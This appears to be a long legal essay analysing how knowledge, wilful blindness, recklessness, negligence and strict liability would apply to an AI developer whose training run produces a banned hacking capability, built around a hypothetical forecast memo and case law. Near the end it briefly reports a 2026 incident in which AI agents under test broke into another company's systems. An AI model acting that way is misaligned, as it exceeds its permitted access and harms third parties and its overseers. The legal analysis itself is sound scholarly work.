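Staples and Rehaif both concerned facts that already existed when the defendant acted. Staples could have fired the rifle, and Rehaif could have checked his immigration status. On 1 March the head of research has no trained model to test yet. The law still requires her to know the facts, but she can know of a future ability only by being practically certain that the model will have it.

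The definition before the Supreme Court also covered weapons that someone could "readily" restore to automatic fire, which resemble the easily modified systems in Sanders and Casar's summary. Under such wording, the prosecutor would probably have to prove that the developer knew how easy the modification would be.

### Applying the tests to a forecast

The February memo's 21% chance of crossing the 50% line is not even a high probability, so it falls short under both tests.

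Now suppose the memo had predicted a score of 75%, with a standard error of 10 points. That forecast is 2.5 standard errors above the line, so if errors are normally distributed, as the table assumes, the chance of crossing it is about 99%. If she believed this, a jury could reasonably find that she was practically certain the run would cross the line. The table uses 99% as a rough stand-in for practical certainty, though no rule sets the threshold there.

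| Standard error | Chance of crossing if the forecast is 75% | Forecast needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | Over 99.9% | 62% |
| 10 points | 99% | 73% |
| 15 points | 95% | 85% |
| 20 points | 89% | 97% |
| 30 points | 80% | Impossible (over 100%) |

An ordinary fit on hard tests has a standard error of about 31 points, so even if it predicted a perfect score, a developer could not be 99% sure that the run would cross a 50% line. The hinted method has a standard error of 6 points, so a forecast of 64% would be enough. Better forecasting therefore makes developers easier to convict when the forecast is above the line.

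The 99% figure also assumes that the method works. If there is a 5% chance that it fails completely on break-in tasks, leaving the model equally likely to land on either side of the line, the overall chance falls from 99.4% to about 97%. A defence lawyer would emphasise this point, since nobody has yet tried the hinted method on multi-step tasks.

The head of research might also plan to test the model every week and end the run as soon as it approaches the line. She may then be certain that a full run would cross the line, but not that her run will. The jury would have to decide whether she really intended to stop. A written stopping rule that a named person had the authority to enforce would support her claim, which would be less convincing if the company had already promised customers the finished model.

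The same problem can also arise within a single company. If it plans 20 independent runs, each with a 21% chance of producing a forbidden model, its managers could be about 99% sure that at least one run will produce such a model without knowing that any particular run will. On this evidence, a charge based on one run would fail, but a charge under a statute that prohibited the programme as a whole might succeed.

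### Runs where advance knowledge is realistic

Prediction is easiest when a company repeats its own recipe. Suppose its last model completed 78% of the expert tasks, and it trains another with the same design, data and post-training but more compute. Staff no longer need to extrapolate from models that fail, and the new model would have to score 28 points lower to fall below the line. Random seeds can still change the outcome, though the evidence that they make a large difference comes from small models.

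Copying another developer's recipe gives weaker grounds for certainty, because published accounts leave out details that may matter. Changing the recipe to suppress the ability also weakens those grounds. A company that removes break-in code from its data and trains the model to refuse such requests might honestly expect a lower score. It would still need to consider elicitation, because the model may still be able to break into a network once someone removes the refusals.

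Training directly for the ability can also give a developer this knowledge, though less reliably. A company that rewards its model for every successful intrusion expects the success rate to rise, but how high it can go depends on the training method, as Khatri and colleagues found for mathematics. The company might reasonably be certain that the rate will improve but very unsure that it will reach 50%. The prosecutor would then do better to prove purpose rather than knowledge.

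A developer may also gain this knowledge partway through the run. If the April version completes 60% of the tasks, the ability is an existing fact about a model on the company's computers, so the easier test applies to any decision to continue. This helps the prosecutor only if the statute covers continuing development as well as starting it.

### Wilful blindness

If liability requires knowledge, developers have a reason not to find out whether a run would cross the line. The criminal law doctrine of wilful blindness covers defendants who deliberately avoid the truth. The Supreme Court set out the modern federal test in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), although that was a civil patent case.

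Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, was designing a fryer for the American market. It bought one of its competitor SEB's fryers in Hong Kong, where the product carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents but did not tell him about the copying. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and gave Pentalpha a favourable opinion.

The Supreme Court held that defendants are wilfully blind only if they believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Pentalpha met both requirements. The court could think of no reason for hiding the copying from the lawyer except to prepare a claim of ignorance. It rejected a looser test that required only deliberate indifference to a known risk, because that came too close to recklessness.

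Failing to forecast would not by itself meet this test. If the head of research never thought about hacking, or thought the chance was 21%, she did not believe the probability was high. In the second case, refusing further trials would not turn her suspicion into knowledge.

Suppose instead that she thought the ability was very likely. Her staff had scheduled small-scale trials for February, and she cancelled them with the message "I don't want these numbers in writing". Cancelling the trials was a deliberate step, and the message shows why she took it. A closer parallel to Pentalpha would be a company that commissions an outside forecast but hides the large collection of break-in code in its training data, so that the forecaster gives an honest but worthless reassurance.

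Declining to run trials because of their cost is different from declining in order to avoid the truth. Realistic attack tests are expensive, and a company can have good reasons to spend the money elsewhere. The Supreme Court did not make a defendant's reasons a separate part of the legal test, but they are often the best evidence of whether the defendant was trying to avoid the truth.

A more basic difficulty with applying wilful blindness on 1 March is that the finished model did not yet exist. Pentalpha could have discovered an existing patent, but small-scale trials could only have given the head of research a better estimate of what her model would do. The federal test, like section 2.02(7), refers to a fact that "exists", so she could argue that nobody can be blind to something that hasn't happened. A prosecutor could answer that the trials would have revealed existing facts about the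 recipe, but the statute would still require practical certainty about the result. It isn't clear that a court would accept wilful blindness in place of that certainty.

Justice Kennedy, the only dissenter in the fryer case, thought that wilful blindness should not substitute for knowledge. He complained that the court had apparently endorsed the doctrine for federal criminal law without hearing from criminal defence lawyers. But he accepted that a jury may infer *actual* knowledge from a person's efforts to avoid confirming what they already believe. So even if the doctrine did not apply on 1 March, the cancelled trials could be strong evidence that the head of research was already practically certain.

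### Purpose and attempt

A developer who wants the forbidden ability can be guilty without an accurate forecast. Purpose doesn't depend on the odds, and under the *Model Penal Code* it also satisfies a requirement of knowledge. If the head of research ordered the run hoping to get a model that could break into networks, and the run produced one, the 21% forecast would not be a defense.

Good motives would not change this. A security company might want such a model to find weaknesses in hospitals' networks before criminals do. It still aims to create the ability, so unless the statute exempts defensive work, it could be easier to convict than a careless company that produced the same model by accident.

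A condition on the aim usually makes no difference either. Suppose the company plans to train a model for intrusion only if a rival releases one first. The code treats a conditional purpose as a purpose unless the condition removes the harm the law was meant to prevent, and a rival's release doesn't remove it.

A company's stated ambitions can be too general to prove its purpose in a particular run. If it tells investors it is trying to build superintelligence, any one run may be only a step towards that long-term aim. The prosecutor would need evidence that staff hoped the model from that run would reach the level in the statute.

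If the model falls short of the line, the charge would be attempt, which generally requires more than recklessness. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *First Draft of Report 7* would accept either a conscious desire for the result or a belief that it is practically certain.

Under that approach, if police stopped the run in April, a head of research who wanted the model to have the ability could be guilty of attempt. With the same 21% forecast, one who wanted only a good programming assistant would not be, even if she had consciously taken the risk and the statute punished recklessness. To stop her run early, authorities would need another power, such as a court order or a compute limit.

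### Knowledge after the run

A ban on possession avoids most of these difficulties, because by July the model already has the ability. The Supreme Court noted in *Staples* that firing a fully automatic weapon makes its nature obvious to the owner. The testers' logs could make the model's ability similarly obvious to the head of research, though testing a model takes more care than firing a gun.

Wilful blindness also fits much better in July. If she strongly suspects that the finished model can break into networks and tells the testers to skip those tasks, she is avoiding a fact that exists and that they could discover. Her belief could be enough even if it falls short of practical certainty.

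There could be a dispute over how long the company needs to delete the model, since it might have to find copies on backup systems and with cloud suppliers. Whether the head of research personally possesses the model is a separate question, since she may know all about it but have no authority to delete it.

The invented company could also learn of the ability long after July, with no change to the weights, if someone found a better way to elicit it. If the model had scored 40% in the July tests and an outside researcher published a set-up in October that raised the score to 60%, the company might have possessed a forbidden model since June. Its staff would first know this when they read the researcher's results.

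## Could a developer be reckless about crossing the line?

To prove recklessness, a prosecutor doesn't need to show practical certainty, so the February memo's 21% might be enough. Under the *Model Penal Code*, the head of research must have consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and doing so must have been a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would act. Whether the ability was a result of the run or an existing fact hardly matters here, though it mattered a great deal for knowledge, because the definition of recklessness covers a risk that an element "exists or will result".

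### How large a risk has to be

In April 1997 Nathan Hall, a former ski racer, was skiing at Vail when he flew off a knoll, hit another skier and killed him. A Colorado district court upheld the dismissal of a manslaughter charge because it found that skiing too fast did not have a more than 50% chance of killing someone. In *People v. Hall* (2000), the Colorado Supreme Court reversed and sent the case to trial. It held that a risk can be substantial even when the chance of harm is well below 50%, if the potential harm is serious enough. Its example was a person who puts one bullet in a revolver, points it at someone's head and pulls the trigger, where the chance of death is at most one in six.

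The head of research's 21% is higher than that, but the comparison is unfair to her because the revolver kills somebody when it fires, while a model that crosses the line in June has not yet hurt anyone. Her lawyer would multiply the 21% by the chance that a forbidden model then leads to an attack. If that chance is 2%, the risk of an attack is 0.42%, or about 1 in 240.

The prosecutor would reply that the offence is building the model, so the relevant risk is 21%. That is the better reading of what the defendant must have foreseen. But a jury can't judge how serious that risk was without considering what such a model might do, so the 1 in 240 chance of shutting down several hospitals matters too. The lower figure might not help her much, because even that chance is serious. The Colorado court did not need a high figure in Hall's case, where a detective knew of only two other fatal collisions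 between skiers at Vail in eleven years.

No fixed percentage makes a risk substantial. A jury might find a 1% chance of a model that can guide a novice through making a pandemic virus substantial, but not a 60% chance of one that can get past spam filters. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which explains that state's version of the code, accepts that nobody can define the forbidden risks precisely. It quotes the code's Reporter, who admitted that any statement of the final test "begs the question" in the end, because the jury has to decide whether the conduct deserves condemnation.

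### What she was aware of

If she read the February memo and believed it, she was aware of the risk, even if she wasn't thinking about it when she gave the order on 1 March. Greenberg (2023) argues in *Awareness and the Recklessness/Negligence Distinction* that the relevant awareness is a standing state, like a belief. A driver who shifts to a lower gear before a roundabout is aware that she needs to, even if she never consciously thinks about it.

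The answer would change if the developer believed the risk was lower. Suppose the forecasters had told her that the method's standard error was 5 points when it was really 15. She would have believed that the chance of crossing the line was 0.8%, when it was really 21%. The Colorado Supreme Court held that a person is not reckless if she is not actually aware that she is creating a substantial and unjustifiable risk, even if she should have been aware of it. An honest but overconfident developer is therefore negligent at most, unless the jury considers 0.8% a substantial risk for that ability.

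Jurors don't have to believe a defendant who says she was too confident to see the risk. Without an admission, they can infer awareness from a person's training and experience, or from what a reasonable person with the same background would have understood. In Hall's case, the prosecution relied on his years as a racer and his coach's lessons in skiing under control. A head of research who has published papers on forecast error would find it hard to persuade a jury that she trusted a standard error of 5 points. But what a reasonable expert would have realised is only evidence of what she realised, and the jury must acquit if it thinks she was unaware of the risk.

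### The best justification, and the reply

Some large risks are justified, so taking them is not reckless. The Colorado Supreme Court gives the example of a surgeon whose operation has a 75% chance of killing a patient who will certainly die without it.

The head of research could make a serious case of this kind. She wanted a programming assistant that would help hospitals find and repair flaws in their software, and the run had a 79% chance of producing a lawful one. She kept the weights on an isolated network, scheduled weekly tests and gave a named colleague the power to stop the run. She might add that a less careful rival would have trained a similar model within months, leaving hospitals to face the danger without the tool.

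The prosecutor would first argue that the hospitals, unlike a surgery patient, never agreed to the risk, and that the company had safer options, which the patient lacks. Suppose the memo also estimated that removing the break-in code from the training data would lower the expected score from 38% to 25%. With the same standard error, the chance of crossing the line would fall to about 5%. The company would then have to justify the extra 16 percentage points of risk from keeping the code, and pointing to the value of a programming assistant would not be enough. Every company in the race can also point to a less careful rival, so accepting that excuse from one would mean accepting it from all of them.

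Jurors should count the benefits of the lawful model the defendant was trying to build, but probably not the benefits of the forbidden one. The code tells them to consider the nature and purpose of her conduct. The prosecutor might argue that no benefit can justify the risk of making a forbidden model, because the legislature banned such models whatever their benefits. But the legislature did not ban every run with a 21% chance of producing one.

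Taking an unjustified risk is reckless only if it is a *gross* deviation from how a law-abiding person would act. Her company's safety policy would be useful evidence of this, as the coach's lessons were in Hall's case. A jury could find her careless but not reckless if she followed a sensible policy and merely misjudged whether the risk was justified. Skipping a required review because a product launch was close would look much worse. Evidence that competitors were taking similar risks would help her, but the comparison is with a law-abiding person, and a jury could conclude that the whole industry had fallen short of that standard.

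Based on the memo alone, prosecutors could easily prove that she was aware of the risk, and a jury could well find it substantial. The verdict would probably depend on whether she had rejected an easy way to reduce the risk.

### The same memo under other tests

English law has a simpler test, which the House of Lords set out in *R v G* in 2003. As E-Law Resources' *R v G & R* summarises the ruling, a person is reckless about a result if they are aware of a risk that it will occur and, in the circumstances known to them, it is unreasonable to take that risk. In that case, two boys set fire to newspapers behind a shop, threw them under a wheelie bin and left, assuming the fire would burn itself out. It spread to the shop and caused more than £1 million of damage. The House of Lords quashed their convictions.

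This wording does not require a substantial risk or a gross deviation, so the February memo would be stronger evidence in an English court. A developer who believed the risk was only 0.8% could still be reckless if taking it was unreasonable. Australia's federal code sits between the two. According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Recklessness in Australia and other common law jurisdictions*, the defendant must be aware of a substantial risk, and taking it must be unjustifiable in the circumstances known to them.

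Under *dolus eventualis*, the lowest form of intent in civil-law systems, the head of research's attitude to the risk matters as well as her estimate of it. If she answered the memo with "if it can break in, we'll sell it to the army", she accepted the outcome. If she answered "I'm confident it will stay under, and we'll stop if it doesn't", she may be guilty only of conscious negligence, even though the estimate was 21% in both cases.

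The philosopher Antony Duff has proposed a similar test for English-speaking countries. As Greenberg describes it, a reckless person accepts the risk as one worth taking for the sake of the project, while a negligent person is "pained" to discover it. Duff thinks people can sometimes show this acceptance by failing to notice a risk, if it is so closely tied to what they are doing that only indifference explains the failure. Greenberg objects that accepting a risk is a way of responding to it, and people can't respond to a risk they are unaware of. The objection matters here because a court applying Duff's test could convict a developer who never thought about hacking.

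In *Banditt v The Queen* (2005), a defendant in Australia tried to use a test of attitude to narrow liability. He had been convicted of breaking into a house and sexually assaulting the woman inside. His lawyer argued that the prosecution had to prove an attitude of "Even if I knew, I would continue", as well as awareness of a risk that she did not consent. The High Court of Australia dismissed his appeal.

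International criminal law normally requires more than any of these. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge by default (Coco, 2026, *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*). The person must mean to cause a consequence or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The court has interpreted this strictly, and Coco expects the unpredictability of AI systems to make such certainty hard to prove.

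Recklessness is enough for some international crimes under other rules. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it for attacks on civilians, following a Red Cross commentary that describes a person who is not certain of a result but "accepts the possibility of it happening". Coco applies this to a general who knows that an autonomous weapon has mistaken civilians for fighters before, but uses it anyway, and it kills people by making the same error. Most developers have less evidence than that before a training run. Training a model is not an international crime today, so Article 30 matters here mainly as a warning to anyone drafting a treaty on dangerous AI. If the treaty copied Article 30's default rule, prosecutors could prove nothing useful with the February memo.

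| Test | What she must have foreseen | What else the prosecutor needs | The 21% memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Penal Code | A substantial risk | No justification, and a gross deviation | Could go either way |
| Australian federal code | A substantial risk | No justification | Somewhat stronger for the prosecution |
| *R v G* | A risk | That taking it was unreasonable | Stronger still |
| *Dolus eventualis* | The result as a real possibility | That she accepted it | Depends on her reply |
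| Article 30 | That the result will occur in the ordinary course of events | Nothing more about the result | Not enough |

In the United States, the choice between recklessness and knowledge is largely up to the legislature. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires a state to prove recklessness, but nothing more, before it can punish someone for making threats. Colorado had convicted Billy Counterman for sending hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, without proving that he understood how threatening they were.

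The case was about free speech, so it doesn't set the fault level for an AI offence, but its reasoning is useful to someone drafting one. The court thought a fault requirement protects lawful conduct near the line, which people would otherwise avoid for fear of misjudging where the line is. But it also thought that requiring more than recklessness would let off people who had "consciously accepted a substantial risk of inflicting serious harm". Both concerns apply to AI. About four in five runs with the head of research's forecast would produce a lawful model, and a recklessness offence would discourage all of those runs. An offence requiring knowledge would discourage hardly any runs, even among the one in five that would cross the line.

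### Must she have foreseen this ability?

The February memo was specifically about breaking into networks, but most evidence of what developers foresee is much vaguer. Suppose a second company does an identical run without commissioning a forecast, and its model also crosses the line. Before the run, its head of research knew only what everyone in the field knows, that large runs sometimes produce abilities nobody expected.

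The code's wording favours the developer, because the risk she disregards must be a risk of the particular element, here the listed ability. A sense that something surprising may happen is not awareness of that risk. In *R v G*, the boys knew they had lit a fire, but they were not reckless about the shop because they had not realised that the fire might reach it.

*People v. Hall* helps show how specific the foresight has to be. For manslaughter, the defendant must disregard a risk of death, but it can be a risk to anyone on the slope. By analogy, the second head of research would have to foresee that her model might be able to break into networks, but not which hospital it could enter, what method it would use or that it would score 53%. The Colorado Supreme Court also warned against describing conduct too generally. One electrician in Connecticut had wired a 120-volt heater to a 240-volt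 circuit, which sounds harmless if described only as "installing a heater". The warning helped the prosecution in Hall's case, but here it helps the defence, because "training a large model" is just as general and leaves out whatever made this run dangerous.

On the other hand, a person can be seriously at fault without picturing the exact harm. Someone who drives through a town at twice the speed limit may think that it's dangerous without ever thinking that they might kill a child. *Opaque Recklessness* (Ferzan, 2001) examines people like this, who know their conduct is risky but don't think through the specific harm. The argument is particularly strong for AI, because a law that requires developers to foresee the specific ability that emerges can't cover the unforeseen abilities that legislators fear most.

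However, Ferzan does not think the existing code covers such people. She rejects the argument that they chose to risk death because they chose to risk harm and the harm turned out to be death, since this misdescribes what was in their minds. She instead proposes a new mental state that combines a conscious decision to do something dangerous with a *preconscious* appreciation of the exact risk. This would cover a head of research who understands, without ever spelling it out, that a model trained to write excellent code will probably write exploits too, but not one who knows only that training can have surprising results.

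The length of the statute's list also matters. Suppose that one large run in three produces an important unexpected ability, and that it is equally likely to be any of 20 kinds. If the statute lists one of the 20, a developer who knows only these general rates would put the chance that a run unexpectedly produces it at about 1.7%. If the statute lists six, as the Sanders and Casar bill does, the chance of an unexpected ability that is on the list rises to 10%. A court might also treat the six as alternative ways of meeting a single element. A developer who foresaw a risk of *some* listed ability would then have foreseen enough, even if she had no idea which.

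#### Warnings and risk reports as evidence

Prosecutors would try to use what companies have published to prove that a developer was aware of a specific risk rather than of AI risk in general. Some of this material is weak evidence. A chief executive who signs a statement that AI could be catastrophic has not identified a particular capability or training run, and Anthropic's Risk Reports deal mostly with models that already exist.

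Other statements relate much more closely to the charge, such as OpenAI's December 2025 warning about hacking and Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview. If the second head of research had read both before her run, she could hardly say the possibility had never occurred to her. If she said she had thought it remote for her own model, the prosecutor would need evidence from inside the company to disprove that.

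If general awareness were enough, nearly every frontier developer would meet the awareness requirement before every run. When a model crossed the line, its developer could avoid conviction only with arguments about the size of the risk, justification or gross deviation. Conviction would be almost automatic if the court also accepted that no benefit can justify a banned model. Prosecutors could use a company's public warnings to prove its awareness, and the frankest warnings would be the strongest evidence.

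If the court required specific awareness, the first head of research could go to prison because she commissioned and read a forecast, while the second, who took the same risk with the same plan, would go free because she did not. Like a knowledge requirement, this rule would discourage forecasting.

The second result is less common than it seems, because judges and juries are sceptical of convenient ignorance. The judges in *Banditt* quoted two English law lords. Lord Bingham, in *R v G*, did not expect a jury to believe that a defendant never thought of a risk when all the evidence shows that he must have. Lord Edmund-Davies, in an earlier case, distinguished "It never crossed my mind" from an admission that the defendant "closed his mind" to a risk. A person must realise that a risk exists before they can close their mind to it. So if the second head of research cancelled a trial because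 she was worried about the result, the cancellation would be evidence that she had seen the risk. Recklessness, unlike wilful blindness, would not require her to have thought the ability highly probable.

The most defensible rule is that a developer is reckless only if she foresaw the *kind* of ability on the list, and that general knowledge can help to prove she did. Such proof is now realistic for hacking, because earlier models have shown the ability and their developers have described how it arose. It would be much harder to get for an ability that no model has ever had, so a recklessness offence would work better against dangers that have already appeared than against the first system to cross a new line.

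### Poor forecasts and the fault they support

A forecast too uncertain to prove knowledge can still prove recklessness. Three hypothetical developers have models with expected scores of 20%, 38% and 75%. As before, the legal line is at 50% and errors are normally distributed. The table gives each model's chance of crossing the line.

| Standard error | Expected score 20% | Expected score 38% | Expected score 75% |
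|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | Almost 0 | 0.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 15 points | 2% | 21% | 95% |
| 30 points | 16% | 34% | 80% |

With a standard error of 5 points, the law can easily distinguish these developers, because the first two face little risk of crossing the line and the third knows that she is about to commit a crime. With a standard error of 30 points, none of them has knowledge, but all three are aware of a risk about as large as the revolver's or larger, even the first, whose model is forecast to score 30 points below the line. Ordinary methods have errors of about this size on hard tests, so recklessness is the fault level that best fits current forecasting.

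The defence could reasonably object that a 34% chance calculated from a wide error band mostly reflects ignorance, unlike a revolver's odds, which come from counting its chambers. If a developer has no idea what her model will be able to do, it seems odd to hold that she was aware of a one-in-three risk. But a developer who honestly thinks "I can't tell whether this will happen" knows that she hasn't ruled it out, and the code doesn't require her to have a reliable number. The objection is stronger on gross deviation, because a law-abiding person facing a risk that nobody can measure well might reasonably go ahead in small steps, testing as she goes. A jury should treat a developer who did that differently from one who started the full run at once.

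Easily obtained information is also more valuable when the error band is wide. If three weeks of small trials would have cut the standard error from 30 points to 5, the second developer could have learned whether her 34% risk was closer to zero or to certainty. Skipping the trials doesn't change the risk she was aware of, but it makes taking that risk much harder to justify.

### Whose awareness counts

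So far the head of research has both read the forecast and ordered the run, but in a large company different people may do each. Coco calls this the "problem of many hands", in which programmers, engineers, companies and officials all contribute to an AI system, which makes it hard to find one person responsible for what it does.

Suppose a forecaster calculates the 21% chance and sends it to a manager, who writes in a summary that the model is "unlikely to reach the threshold". The head of research reads the summary and approves the run. The forecaster understands the risk but has no power to stop the run. The summary is accurate, but the head of research could read "unlikely" as 2% when the manager meant 21%. She is reckless only if she herself was aware of a substantial risk, so the prosecutor would have to prove how she understood the word.

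Coco gives an example of how the law can combine people's roles. A data analyst hides a targeting system's errors, an engineer overrides its safeguards and a general authorises the strike. All three can be guilty because they shared a plan that was virtually certain to end in a crime. The company's staff shared a plan to build a programming assistant but no criminal purpose, and a 21% chance is far below virtual certainty.

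When a committee approves a training run, the prosecutor must prove each member's state of mind separately. If three executives vote in favour, believing the chance of crossing the line is 1%, 21% and 60% respectively, the first may be innocent and the other two reckless. Minutes that record only a unanimous vote would not help the prosecutor show what each executive believed.

Prosecuting the company can be easier. American federal courts generally attribute to a company what its employees do and know in the course of their work, if they are acting at least partly for its benefit. Some courts have gone further and added together what different employees knew. Recklessness is still difficult to prove by combining what different employees knew and did, because it requires someone to *consciously disregard* a risk. If the forecaster was aware of the risk and the head of research took it, nobody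 at the company consciously disregarded it unless one of them did both.

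## Negligence, strict liability and a duty to forecast

If guilt depends on awareness, the head of research who commissioned the February memo is easier to convict than her counterpart at the second company, who ordered the same run without a forecast. A company's lawyers could therefore advise against forecasting dangerous abilities. The doctrine of wilful blindness wouldn't prevent this, because it applies only to people who already think the ability is highly probable.

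*The Foreseeability Paradox* (Rane, 2026) describes a general version of this problem. Ordinary people can't predict how an AI system will misbehave, and the companies that could find out, given time and money, have the least incentive to try. The paper mainly covers finished systems and civil claims, such as a lawsuit over a self-driving car that hits a jaywalker. But the problem is worse before training, when nobody outside the company has seen the plan or the small test models.

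Rane's solution relies on presumptions. Courts would presume that AI behaves less predictably than people do, and that nobody should use it where its decisions could seriously harm someone. Regulators would presume that users will mistake AI systems for something human-like, and that developers need incentives to test for safety and share the results. A company could rebut the courts' presumptions by publishing analyses of its model's behaviour, submitting the model to independent testers, letting outsiders check the data and code, and reviewing each new use. A company that had not investigated its model would have no such evidence to use in its defence.

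Rane's claim that the leading developers publish no such testing goes too far. Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI cited a public safety scorecard when it defended a lawsuit over GPT-4o. But a company that publishes many tests can still have an incentive to avoid one whose results might be damaging.

Presumptions are also less useful to a prosecutor than to someone suing for damages. In an American criminal trial, the prosecution must prove every element beyond reasonable doubt, and the judge can't order the jury to presume any of them. So a legislature that wants to stop defendants from benefiting from ignorance has to change the offence itself.

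Changing the level of fault required would not completely remove the incentive to avoid investigating risks. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that any company that investigates its product's risks creates evidence for its opponents, even though it can also cite the investigation as proof of care. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, are more optimistic, citing research on nuclear power that found thorough safety records reduced operators' exposure to liability. But regulators require nuclear operators to keep records, while an AI company with no such duty can choose which records to create.

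### What a reasonable developer would have forecast

Negligence, the lowest of the *Model Penal Code*'s four levels of fault, covers a risk that a person should have seen but did not, so a defendant who says the risk never occurred to them helps the prosecutor. A legislature would have to expressly require negligence, since recklessness is the default.

To convict the second head of research, the jury would need to know both that she skipped the forecast and what a reasonable developer in her position would have learned from one. Suppose a proper forecast in February would have put the score at 20%, with a standard error of 5 points. The chance of crossing the 50% line would have been almost nil, so there was no substantial risk for her to perceive, even if the model later crossed it unexpectedly. If the forecast would have been 38% with a standard error of 15 points, she should have perceived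 a 21% risk.

Somebody has to reconstruct that forecast after the result is known, which puts the defendant at risk. Different methods can give very different forecasts, as the ordinary and hinted methods did for one mathematics competition. An expert witness who knows the July result can choose whichever method would have predicted it. A fair reconstruction would use only methods that competent developers knew about on 1 March, and would include the usual size of those methods' errors.

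The jury would then have to decide whether she should have used a better method than her rivals did. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), courts in civil cases treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. But following common practice isn't a complete defence. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court found a breach of duty after comparing the cost of a radio with the value of the lost cargo.

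We can make the same comparison here. The planned run uses 20,000 chips for 52 days, or about 25 million chip-hours, which cost $50 million at an assumed $2 each. Testing three smaller models on 40 expert tasks, with five attempts at each, would cost at most about $3 million, and training small models on 1% of the run's compute would add $500,000. A forecast would therefore add about 7% to the budget, which seems a reasonable price for information about a possible 21% risk.

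A civil court can find negligence if a company failed to take reasonable care, but a criminal jury has to find a *gross* deviation from that standard. If no rival forecasts hacking ability before training, a company that skips the forecast may be careless but not grossly so. Skipping it will look much worse once several companies make these forecasts routinely.

### Where civil negligence goes further

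In tort law, which governs civil claims for injury, negligence means failing to take reasonable care to avoid harming others. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that this standard is useless when an AI system causes harm through behaviour that nobody could predict or prevent, because a court can't name a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model at all may have been the careless act, drawing on Lord Reid's remark in a 1951 English case that people should not play cricket on a ground where they can't do so without substantial risk.

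Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer, sued over a model's dangerous behaviour, had argued that the behaviour was impossible to predict. The developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. Ramakrishnan would also let injured people take their case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if they showed that a model had clearly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a user's suicide.

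Criminal law requires more than civil law because a convicted defendant may go to prison. An injured person who sues has to show only that the defendant was more likely than not careless, while a prosecutor has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant was grossly careless about the capability listed in the statute. A jury can't infer all of that from the fact that the model turned out to be dangerous.

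Sometimes a model will cross the capability threshold even though nobody was careless. The ability may be new to that model, or it may depend on the random seed. It may also arise only from a combination of choices by several teams, each harmless on its own. As with recklessness, if a court could find fault based on the general knowledge that large runs produce surprises, the fault requirement would have almost no effect.

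Singapore's Penal Code Review Committee considered this problem in 2018. It drafted an offence of creating danger by rashly or negligently making, altering or using a computer program, with a maximum sentence of one year. The committee recognised that this offence would not cover harm from programs that learn new behaviour by themselves, so it drafted a second one for people who knowingly fail to take reasonable steps when a program in their care is likely to hurt someone. The second offence would be useful in July, when the invented company has a finished model in its care, but not in March.

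### Strict liability and the officer in charge

Under strict liability, prosecutors do not have to prove that a defendant knew or should have known what a model could do. American courts have accepted something close to this for food and drugs. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the head of a company that had shipped misbranded and adulterated drugs, even though the jury had not convicted the company itself. The prosecution did not have to prove that he was aware of any wrongdoing. The court said that such laws place the burden on a person "standing in responsible relation to a public danger".

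In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the principle to a much larger business. Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees and 874 shops. Inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, after an earlier warning about conditions in Philadelphia. Park said he had relied on his subordinates to deal with the problem. The court upheld his conviction, holding that officers with enough authority must seek out and correct violations, and take steps to prevent them. An officer can escape liability by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

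The head of research clearly had authority over the training run, and her chief executive probably did too. Neither could easily claim to have been powerless, since they could have decided not to start it. But Park's warehouse already existed, so he could have sent someone to look for rats. His duty to seek out violations is more like testing the model in July than predicting its abilities in March.

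A strict liability offence would give her a good reason to forecast. Suppose her rough estimate is 38% with a standard error of 30 points, so the chance of crossing the line is 34%. Small trials would cut the error to 5 points. If she starts only when the new forecast is 40% or lower, each run she starts has at most about a 2% chance of crossing the line. But she would also cancel about a fifth of the runs that would have stayed below it.

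The effect after training is less welcome, because a July test can only reveal a crime that she has already committed and has no defence to. She would have a strong reason to leave the worrying tasks out of the test, although the public would be safer if she included them.

Courts resist strict liability when the possible sentence is long. Park was fined only $250. In *Staples*, the Supreme Court required knowledge partly because the crime carried up to 10 years in prison, and the Sanders and Casar bill allows up to 20. Congress could state explicitly that no fault is necessary, but someone could then face 20 years in prison for a mistake that a careful person could make.

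Severe penalties also stop deterring a company once it has nothing more to lose. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion choosing between two ways of releasing a model. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it may as well choose the more profitable release. Under a negligence rule, extra care might save it, because a jury could find that it had behaved reasonably. Forced dissolution, which the Sanders and Casar bill would allow, has the same problem, because a company that faces dissolution for building any forbidden model has little more to fear from building a worse one.

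### A crime of failing to prevent

*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) proposes a compromise between negligence and strict liability. The proposal responds to an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A person who did the same would have committed several crimes, but an AI system can't be guilty of one. Slabe thinks no existing offence squarely fits OpenAI's conduct.

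The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute, and that the defendant company had developed and deployed the system. Deployment would include use inside the company. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm.

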